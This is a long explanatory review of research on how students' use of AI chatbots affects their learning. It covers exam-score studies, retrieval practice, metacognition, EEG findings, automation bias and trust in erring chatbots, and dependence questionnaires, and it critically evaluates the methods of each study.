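Outsourced homework does not easily explain the results by subject. In the survey, 66% of students said they used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30 to 40% for any other subject. So at most about half of AI users could have used it for politics or geography. If only those students lost marks in these subjects, they would have had to lose more than half their marks to bring the average down by 27%. Either students underreported their AI use by a lot, or the loss came from something broader than outsourced homework in each subject, such as paying less attention to schoolwork in general.

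According to the researchers, a county could miss a loss this large because most students had started using AI recently. The county's average exam score was therefore only 3.4% lower over the first two school years and 9.9% lower by June 2025. Each teacher also saw only one subject, where falls of 20% were not especially rare even without AI.

No other team appears to have replicated the study or published a formal critique of it. Riley asked three education researchers to review the methods informally, and all three approved. The evidence makes it likely that unsupervised AI use lowered exam scores in this county, but 1.4 SD is probably too high an estimate of what AI itself did. It would also be risky to apply the figure elsewhere, including to tools that a school provides, such as the course tutor in a university trial described by Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance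 and engagement. Or does it?*

### Word problems and graph problems

American data that don't depend on students' memories suggest the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Surveys would have been less reliable, since an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and others found that more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

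The records do not show whether a student had a chatbot open, so the researchers inferred AI use by comparing two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving points on it inside the platform. If students were using AI, they should have become faster at word problems after ChatGPT's release but not at graph problems. This is difference-in-differences again, but it compares types of problem instead of groups of students.

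Over nearly three years, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change in grade 5, where children presumably have less freedom to use AI. Times on the graph problems stayed about the same.

To check whether students had simply become more efficient, Rismanchian and colleagues also examined a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Time spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when students took the test unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. This difference is hard to explain unless many of the unsupervised students were getting answers from AI.

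The evidence on learning is much thinner. It consists of 6,698 answers to 66 questions from supervised placement tests, which the platform had assigned at random instead of choosing them to suit the student. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The corresponding fall in marks is smaller. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 53% now do. The uncertainty is wide enough that the new figure in this example could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%.

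In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make results better without supervision and worse with it. But the two changes may have different causes. AI use during the test would explain the rise. The fall under supervision might have come from weaker reading, for example, since word problems require more reading and many of these students had been at school during the pandemic. However, weak readers would probably also have taken longer over the word problems, and supervised students did not take longer.

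The study also cannot show whether the students who copied answers in practice were the ones who failed tests, because its data on study time and its data on test results come from different groups. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, but the study covers only mathematics.

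If the supervised loss is real, it averages roughly 0.16 SD across students who used AI and those who didn't. The comparable average for the Chinese county in June 2025 would be about 0.4 SD on a single subject's scale. The American figure leaves out any harm that affected word problems and graph problems equally, so the true gap between the two countries could be smaller.

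## Why would help with a task weaken learning?

Help weakens learning when it takes away work the student would have learned from. Researchers have proposed four ways this could happen: students lose practice at producing answers, they stop checking their own understanding, fluent text makes them feel they have understood when they haven't, and each gap in their knowledge makes the next lesson harder.

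### Lost practice

Recalling something strengthens the memory of it more than rereading it does. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short prose passages. Some students then reread the passage, while others tried to write down what they remembered, with no feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the students who had practised recall remembered considerably more after two days and after a week, even though rereading had made students more confident.

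Recalling information from memory, which psychologists call retrieval practice, is a standard example of a desirable difficulty, a struggle that makes knowledge last. The student has to be able to succeed, because staring at a blank page teaches very little.

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies this research to chatbots. It relies on a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork that distinguished performance from learning. A student who crams the night before a test, for example, may do well on it and remember little later.

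When students ask a chatbot for an answer, they read it instead of trying to recall it. Missing that practice is unlikely to be the whole problem. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, it did little harm on an immediate test and led to a loss some days later, but the students with the plain chatbot in Turkey and the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments did worse within minutes. A likely reason is that many had never worked out the method, so they had nothing to recall.

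*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) similarly reports that students with ChatGPT scored higher than the comparison group on a coding task, averaging 89%, but lower on a quiz about the same problems immediately afterwards, averaging 41%. They were still behind on another quiz 48 hours later. The quiz results show poor memory of the work students had submitted, which isn't quite the same as being unable to write a new program.

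An experiment by Kreijkes and others compared reading with note-taking, a more active way of studying. Walker and Vorvoreanu describe it in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review for Microsoft, which sells AI tools to schools. The 344 high school students each studied two short passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. For one passage, all the students explored the topic with a chatbot and took no notes. For the other, some took notes without the chatbot and the rest took notes with it available.

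Three days later, taking notes without the chatbot led to the best retention, comprehension and free recall (writing down whatever one remembers), and using the chatbot without notes led to the worst. Adding the chatbot to note-taking therefore seems to have removed some of the benefit of taking notes. More than a quarter of the students who used the chatbot and took notes copied and pasted heavily, which would have spared them from selecting and rephrasing the material. These results support the broad idea that producing something teaches more than reading it. They are weaker evidence about retrieval in particular, because students can take notes with the passage in front of them.

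### Lost self-monitoring

A student who tries a problem alone finds out whether they can solve it. Noticing this and deciding what to do next are part of metacognition, which means planning, monitoring and judging one's own thinking. Reading a chatbot's solution instead lets the student skip these steps.

Fan and others named this "metacognitive laziness" in a 2024 paper that Yan and colleagues treat as important evidence. Fan's team randomly assigned 117 university students to four groups. All the students did some reading, wrote an essay and then revised it. During the revision, one group could consult ChatGPT, another a human expert, and another a set of checklist tools based on the marking criteria. The control group had no extra support. The researchers recorded what students did on screen and sorted the actions into processes such as planning, reading and evaluation.

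The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of every other group, including the group with the expert. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply it elsewhere. With about 29 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest loss or gain in learning.

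The evidence of laziness comes mostly from the order of the students' actions. ChatGPT users kept moving between their draft and the chatbot, while the control group moved between the draft, the reading and the task instructions. How often students took each action is less worrying. The ChatGPT group looked at the instructions and marking criteria more than the control group did, and the researchers found no difference in planning or monitoring. The checklist group evaluated its work more than the control group did, but the ChatGPT and human-expert groups did not.

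Fan and others acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. Yan and colleagues cite the experiment to argue that handing over this kind of thinking can reduce students' motivation, but intrinsic motivation did not differ significantly among the four groups.

Researchers have only just begun to develop better measures. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* describes a scale that researchers in Hong Kong and Australia published in May 2026. It measures students' tendency to leave goal setting, checking their comprehension and reflecting on their work to AI. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), students who routinely used generative AI reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking in their courses. The tendency was stronger among students who were more confident with computers and more willing to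 take risks. These are self-reports, and students who disliked reflecting may have adopted AI sooner.

### The feeling of understanding

A good explanation is easy to follow, and students can mistake that ease for knowledge. A student who reads that the second fraction is 4/9 because one red marble has been removed will probably agree at once. Agreeing feels much like being able to solve the problem, so the student stops studying too soon.

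Several experiments have found the overconfidence that this account predicts. In Turkey, the students who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Microsoft's review describes experiments by Lehmann and others in which students who learned Python with a language model rated their skills more highly than their graded work justified. It also describes a task by Urban and others in which students had to improve a toy, and the more useful they found ChatGPT, the more they overestimated the quality and originality of their own ideas.

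None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluent text. The students had also just finished a task successfully, and success may make people confident no matter who did the work. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving students the same explanation in a smooth version and an awkward one, then comparing how much they think they know with what they can do.

Some evidence suggests that correcting students' judgment of their own learning helps them learn. Lee and others tested a tool that interrupted people every 15 minutes and asked them to compare their estimate of their own learning with an AI's prediction. The average learning gain was 16.3% with the tool and 7.4% without it. Students who started out overconfident also became slightly better at judging what they knew. However, the tool also helped people find their weak areas, so some of the extra learning may have come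 from that guidance alone.

### Gaps that carry over

If each topic builds on the last, a small loss now could become a larger one later. Suppose a student loses 10 marks on every topic by outsourcing the homework, and part of any existing gap carries over to the next topic. The figures below are invented.

| Share of the gap that carries over | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
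| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If half of the gap carries over to each new topic, it levels off at 20 marks. If the student then goes back to doing the homework, it shrinks to 10 marks on the next topic and 5 on the one after. If the whole gap carries over, it grows for as long as the student keeps outsourcing the homework and never closes by itself.

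In the Chinese county, the loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. This pattern fits the middle row of the table and counts against the bottom row. It would also fit the top row if students gradually came to outsource most of their homework over those six months.

If the effect compounds, students who start with gaps should also find it harder to catch up. In experiments by Lehmann and others, using a language model did the most harm to the students who knew least at the start. In China, though, the strongest students lost the most. A direct test would give students AI for one topic, take it away, and measure how quickly they learned the next topic compared with students who had never had AI. None of the studies described so far did this.

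### When should help improve learning?

Harder work is not always better, although all four explanations might seem to imply that it is. Cognitive load theory, the source of Lodge and Loble's distinction between intrinsic and extraneous work, explains why it isn't. Delikoura and colleagues use a version of the theory that adds a third kind, germane load, which is the effort of fitting new knowledge into long-term memory.

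Suppose a student can hold four things in working memory. The ideas in a problem take up three places, and a badly arranged worksheet takes up two more because the student has to keep turning back to a diagram on another page. That is more than the student can hold, so they lose track of the problem. If a chatbot puts the diagram and the text together, the three ideas fit, leaving one place for connecting them to what the student already knows. If the chatbot solves the problem instead, the student has plenty of working memory free but isn't using it to think about the ideas.

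Rearranging the worksheet should therefore help the student learn, while solving the problem for the student should not. Delikoura and colleagues worry that chatbots often remove useful effort along with wasted effort, because students never have to stop and think about material that is easy enough to read. A study by Stadler and others, cited by Yan and colleagues, fits this concern. Students who researched a scientific controversy with ChatGPT reported less mental load than students who used web search, but they argued and reasoned less well. Finding and comparing sources presumably helped the web search group. However, the Middlebury students whom Contractor and Reyes studied used some of the time they saved on writing to read, and they enjoyed learning more.

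The theory can explain almost any result after the fact. If students learn more, researchers can conclude that the AI removed useless effort, and if students learn less, that it removed useful effort. The theory is testable only if researchers decide beforehand which effort matters for the task and then remove one kind at a time.

### Can brain recordings show the harm?

The most widely discussed evidence about mental effort comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people recruited from Boston-area universities as they wrote essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), in which a cap of electrodes picks up tiny voltage changes at the scalp.

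The participants had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Everyone kept the same method for three sessions. The researchers measured how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, which they took as a sign of communication between parts of the brain. This connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker with Google and weakest with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

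Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had written unaided from the start. This is the main support for the "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle, the idea that relying on AI has a harmful effect that remains when the AI is gone. However, connectivity also rose among the people who switched to ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot itself lowers it.

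That session was too small and too different from the others to support firm conclusions. Participants wrote on topics they had already covered, and the neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this might draw on different mental resources than writing on a new topic. In a commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that no group repeated a topic with its original tool, so the effect of swapping tools can't be separated from the effect of familiarity with the topic. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted its essays more accurately.

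Their other criticisms apply to the whole study:

- By their calculation, it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. This is a strict standard. By the usual 80% standard it would need about 100, still nearly twice as many as it had.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If the groups did not differ at all, about 50 of those tests would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. The paper mentions a correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the researchers applied it.
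- A "significant connection" in the paper is a pair of electrodes whose signals were more closely related in one group than in another. Having fewer of these does not mean that a group had weak connectivity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group actually had more of them than the group without tools.

The ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their essays is weak evidence of failing memory, because a person who pastes in a sentence from ChatGPT never composed it. The Google group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, so using outside help did not by itself impair recall.

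The finding may well be right, since it would be odd if people's brains worked the same way while a chatbot did much of the writing. But brain connectivity doesn't measure learning. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more of it isn't necessarily good or bad. High activity can mean deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. In the terms of cognitive load theory, an EEG can't show whether the effort people were spared was useful or wasted. To show harm, a study would have to test people later, without AI, on what they had learned, and show that the change in brain activity explained their scores.

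Another EEG study, *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), compared several ways of using AI among high school students and found no clear difference. The researchers called it a pilot and warned that they could have missed subtler effects. Even so, Microsoft's review cites Kosmyna and colleagues in suggesting that AI be withheld from students in the early stages of learning. This advice may be sensible, but the note-taking evidence supports it better than the brain recordings do.

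### Which explanations have direct evidence?

A direct test of an explanation changes the proposed cause and checks whether learning changes. The lost-practice explanation has the strongest evidence of this kind. Psychologists have directly varied retrieval in experiments without AI. The closest tests with AI are the note-taking experiment and a 2023 experiment by Kumar and others, in which people learned more mathematics if they tried a problem before getting a language model's help.

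The direct evidence on self-monitoring is partial. Fan and others randomly assigned the support and observed how students worked, but they found no difference in learning that could be attributed to the change in behaviour. Lee and others changed how people judged their own learning, but their tool also gave guidance. The claim that fluent text plays a role is an inference from students' overconfidence. The claim that the effects compound is an inference from exam results and from the way later material in school subjects builds on earlier material.

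A student who copies ten solutions gets no practice, checks nothing and reads ten fluent explanations. If that student then fails the exam, or gives up sooner as some of Liu and colleagues' participants did, we can't tell from the result alone which of the three was responsible.

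## Do students trust AI answers too much?

A student who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer is making a mistake that pilots and doctors made long before chatbots existed. Psychologists call it automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had university students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Some also followed its wrong instructions, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. In studies of breast screening, people who read X-rays with software that marked suspicious areas tended to overlook cancers that the software had left unmarked.

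A chatbot's mistakes may be more persuasive than a cockpit aid's, because a chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose while a cockpit aid only issues an alert or an instruction.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

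People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Chatbot users consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 versus 65 out of 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered people's scores, but they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

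Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. The term is part of their theory that AI is a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) favour a rival theory and argue in *Before You Think* that Shaw and Nave's theory faces significant challenges. The experimental results do not depend on which theory is right.

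The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer alone. More than half of the control group's answers were also wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the whole 14-point fall in accuracy came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it. On that assumption, wrong advice made people miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in about 27 of every 100 consultations.

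The experiment also can't show whether people had stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people consulted the chatbot. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The reliance ratios can't be calculated without those initial answers either.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

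In 2025 Mark Steyvers and others compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the probability the models assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see. People who read the answers with the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how accurate they were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did. The models are now outdated, and people have less room to overestimate a more accurate one, but there is no obvious reason why longer explanations would have become less persuasive.

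Over-trust can also distort people's view of their own work. If a chatbot gets 15 of 20 questions right and a student believes every answer, the student will expect to score 20. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites two logical-reasoning studies by Fernandes and others, with 698 participants in total, in which people using AI were more accurate but substantially overestimated how well they had done. In the first study, 246 people used AI on 20 questions from the American law school admission test. They got about three more right than a reference group that worked without AI, and overestimated their own scores by about four. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the reference group, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The overestimate is more reliable because it compares each person's guess with their actual score, although people often overestimate themselves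 without AI too.

Participants who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly found no sign that experience protects students in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, their survey of 299 science and engineering students. Their statistical model assumes that trust leads students to use AI routinely and that routine use weakens their thinking habits. The survey answers fit that model but show only correlations, so cause and effect could run the other way. The survey also measured students' trust in AI but not the accuracy of its answers, so it can't show that they trusted it too much.

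### Students who met planted errors

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. They could click a button under any chatbot reply to report a problem with it, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

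Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) found that people learning from a chatbot that made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. They got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for people whose chatbot made no errors. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the low practice scores suggest that most did not notice them. People had the chatbot's help during practice, so these scores don't measure what they learned, but the paper reports that undetected errors also harmed learning and people's belief in their own ability. The groups were not fully randomised, so part of the difference may have other causes.

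Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew. This habit doesn't help a beginner in statistics, who knows too little to notice that a reply is wrong. The errors did the most harm to participants who knew the least about the subject, and those who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

Students find more errors when they are asked to look for them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students examined a solution by o1, an OpenAI model, that contained three real mistakes. Eleven students found all three, 12 found one or two, and seven found none. Together they made 50 of the 90 possible detections, or 56%. One student first solved the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as the chatbot, and did not know what to do next.

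Some students do catch errors unprompted. In one conversation in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student asked whether it wasn't 12.167. That student had a figure to compare with ChatGPT's. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) contrasts such errors with convincing but wrong explanations, which can give a student a false idea without any sign that it is wrong.

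People can still learn when an AI's feedback is wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 people to four groups for 12 mathematics problems. Feedback from a language model was always accurate for one group, contained errors half the time for another and contained errors every time for a third. The fourth group got no feedback. The always-accurate and always-faulty groups both improved more than the group without feedback. People in the always-faulty group took longer and felt more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these people noticed the errors, which made them think harder.

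The group with errors half the time did not improve significantly. Perhaps a mixture is worst because learners can't tell which feedback to believe, but the published summary doesn't include a direct test of that group against the other two. Learners also answered the same questions before and after, so some of the improvement may come from remembering those problems. Occasional errors like those in the statistics experiment are much more realistic than constant ones, since no chatbot that students use is wrong every time.

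### What changes as models get more accurate?

Students will tend to check AI answers less as AI improves, and miss a larger share of the errors that remain, because each error takes longer to find. If checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, a student using a chatbot that is right 80% of the time finds an error every five minutes on average. At 98% accuracy, finding one takes 50 minutes. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), an early study of a lecture assistant that was right 97.6% of the time, no user pointed out an error in a message.

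Students can accept fewer wrong answers from a more accurate chatbot even if they check it less. Over 1,000 answers, a student who catches half the errors of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time accepts 100 wrong answers, while a student who never checks a chatbot that is right 98% of the time accepts 20.

A student could reasonably argue that trusting such a tool is good judgement. Suppose that the student is right 60% of the time, the chatbot is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, it will be the chatbot about 97% of the time, or 73% with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Trust that matches a tool's accuracy isn't over-trust, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. The trust shown by participants in their experiments is also easier to understand, because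 ordinary chatbots get short puzzles right much more than half the time and nobody had told the participants that this one was different.

However, a chatbot's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors found factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM, about one in 720. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied a Gemini tutor that helped children program in Scratch, a language made of coloured blocks. Of 1,170 coded items from the classroom, 555 involved a real mistake by the child, and the tutor missed it in 371 of them, or two thirds. It once told a child that some blocks were correctly nested when they were not. A child who has learned to trust chatbots from hundreds of good answers about fractions has no reason to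 expect so many errors in Scratch.

Checking answers also gives students practice, a benefit missing from the argument for trust. A student who works through 50 solutions to check them has done 50 problems, even if all 50 were correct.

### Checking with AI and checking alone

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help with fact-checking teaches people to check facts themselves. The AI system it studied, also called Althea, gathers evidence about news claims. The researchers randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups. One explored the evidence step by step with Althea, another received its verdict with sources, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked a claim themselves using their usual websites or tools. About ten days afterwards, everyone who returned judged five new claims without Althea.

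| Group | Correct judgements, first session | Correct judgements, new claims ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Received Althea's verdict and sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Althea corrected people's beliefs immediately, but afterwards its users judged new claims neither better nor worse than people who had only read the news, so there is no sign that using it damaged their judgement. Random assignment makes this comparison fairly trustworthy. The corrections also partly wore off. On claims from the first session, the two Althea groups' scores fell from about 85% to 58%, still above the news group's 49%.

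The advantage of searching alone is less certain, because the researchers recruited that group separately and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75% of the others. Dropout probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. If the searchers had returned at the same rate as the people who received verdicts, the extra returners would have had to score about 31% to eliminate it, which is slightly worse than guessing among the three possible answers.

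More puzzlingly, the searchers did as well on new claims without tools as they had on the earlier ones with them. That would be a surprisingly large gain from one session of about 15 minutes, and some of them may have looked up the new claims as well. Some may also have used a chatbot the first time, since the instructions allowed any tool and Churina and colleagues did not record what people consulted. The result fits the evidence that people learn from doing the work themselves, but it needs to be tested again in a randomised study, preferably with students, since these participants were about 42 years old on average.

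### Do explanations, warnings or confidence displays help?

Explaining the AI's answers does not reliably reduce over-trust. In the experiments on AI advice, explanations sometimes made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. The finding by Steyvers and others about length is consistent with this.

Warning students that an AI can make mistakes may not make them consult it less. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who solved equations with hints from a cartoon fox. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should pay careful attention to it. The warned students asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but their error rates and working times did not clearly differ from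 those of the other students. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps students catch one. It also has no result for learning, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that expresses uncertainty about everything doesn't help students decide which answers to check, and they may stop using the good answers too. In the same study, shorter replies helped learners notice logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

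Showing a model's confidence is more useful if the confidence shown varies with the answer. When Steyvers and others reworded explanations to match the model's own confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be right, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the wording would not warn people about a wrong answer the model was confident in.

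Designers can also make users do some checking. Trattner describes a 2026 experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a misleading assistant less when the interface had them take steps to verify its answers. The experiment measured trust at the time, so it is unclear whether the habit would last.

The largest change in behaviour came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious.

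| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

But people also did much better without the chatbot when they had rewards and feedback, so a wrong chatbot still lowered their scores by about 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points for the other group. The figures for working alone come from only one puzzle per person, so the difference between the two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the drop smaller. People received the rewards and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Immediate feedback requires somebody who already knows the answer, which is easy to arrange in a classroom but much harder for a student working alone at home.

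## Do students become dependent on AI and lose agency?

Some students probably become dependent on AI and lose agency, but researchers can't yet say how many, because most studies use questionnaires that don't separate dependence from ordinary heavy use. "Students depend on AI" can mean that they use it habitually, that they function badly or feel distressed without it, or that they have stopped making their own decisions about learning. Usage surveys have established only that students use AI habitually.

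### What dependence questionnaires measure

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante et al., 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them on university students and almost half from China. Researchers in these studies define the problem in three broad ways. Some treat it as an addiction, in which people feel compelled to use AI and can't stop. Others study cognitive over-reliance, in which people hand over thinking they should do themselves. A smaller number study emotional dependence, an attachment to the chatbot as a companion. These can occur separately. For example, a student who has ChatGPT write every essay may feel no attachment to it and easily stop using it after graduating.

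To build a dependence scale, researchers write statements, ask people how strongly they agree with each, and add up the answers. Many then run a factor analysis to see which answers tend to rise and fall together. This can show that the statements have something in common, but not that they measure dependence.

Researchers often adapt the statements from scales for other habits, including social media, smartphones and, in one case, fast food. Most of these scales look for signs of addiction, such as needing more and more of the activity (tolerance) or feeling bad when it stops (withdrawal). Dagnino and colleagues object that this approach assumes AI dependence works like gambling or gaming, when the research ought to test whether it does.

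The table uses four statements that they quote from one scale. The answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are invented.

| Statement | Heavy user who copes without AI | Lighter user who doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | 5 | 2 |
| "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" | 4 | 2 |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | 1 | 4 |
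| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both students score 12, although only the lighter user has trouble doing without the chatbot. With one more point for conversations, the heavy user would score as more dependent.

The names of scales can also mislead. Dagnino and colleagues found that one "functional dependence" scale mostly measures trust in the AI's output. They also found that, of seven studies that defined the problem as cognitive over-reliance, only two used questions that mainly measured it, and three used questions about addiction.

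Almost all of the 37 studies were surveys that asked people how they would manage without AI instead of taking it away. In one exception, an experiment by Park and others, students who had been working with AI did notably worse at problem-solving and coding when it became unavailable. But that drop may only reflect the loss of a useful tool.

### AI use and critical thinking

An often-cited survey seems to show that heavy use of AI weakens thinking. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, partly because they offloaded more mental work. This is the research on critical thinking that Favero and colleagues cite.

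The published questionnaire, however, does not test reasoning. Its eight critical-thinking questions ask people about themselves, such as how often they compare several sources or how confident they are in recognising fake news. A careless reader who is confident about spotting fake news could therefore score higher than a careful reader who is modest about it.

The other measures have similar problems. The examples in the main question about AI use are virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so it covers much more than chatbots. The offloading questions are about Google searches and using a phone to remember things. One is whether technology has made it faster to find information than in the past, and a person could agree without offloading anything. The sample was also unusual, since only 28% of respondents were students and nearly half had doctorates.

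Gerlich reports two different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. The first would mean that AI use accounts for about 24% of the variation in critical-thinking scores, and the second about 46%.

Another table, which should show how critical thinking varies with AI use, has no row for AI use. Its education figures match those in a table about a different outcome, how often people do things that require deep concentration. Gerlich had originally printed the same table twice. The education figures still match after a *Correction* (2025), in which Gerlich replaced one copy and maintained that the conclusions were unaffected.

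Frequent AI users may well think less critically, but this survey is poor evidence for it.

### Which comes first, low confidence or heavy use?

Surveys that link AI dependence to anxiety and depression can't show which came first. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, medical students who scored higher on AI dependence also reported more anxiety (a correlation of 0.34), depression (0.32) and stress (0.28). Dependence may have made students anxious, anxious students may have turned to AI for reassurance, or a hard term may have increased both anxiety and AI use.

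Studies have found conflicting links between AI dependence and students' confidence. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* cites a Peruvian study in which more dependent students had lower academic self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to do academic work. In *AI Dependency, Academic Self-Efficacy, and Depressive Symptoms Among Medical Students*, a Saudi survey, more dependent students had higher self-efficacy but also more symptoms of depression.

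Researchers have to follow the same students over time to test the cycle of low confidence and heavier use that Favero and colleagues propose. Many use a cross-lagged model to test whether, among students who start out equally confident, the more dependent ones are less confident later. They also use it to test whether, among students who start out equally dependent, the less confident ones are more dependent later.

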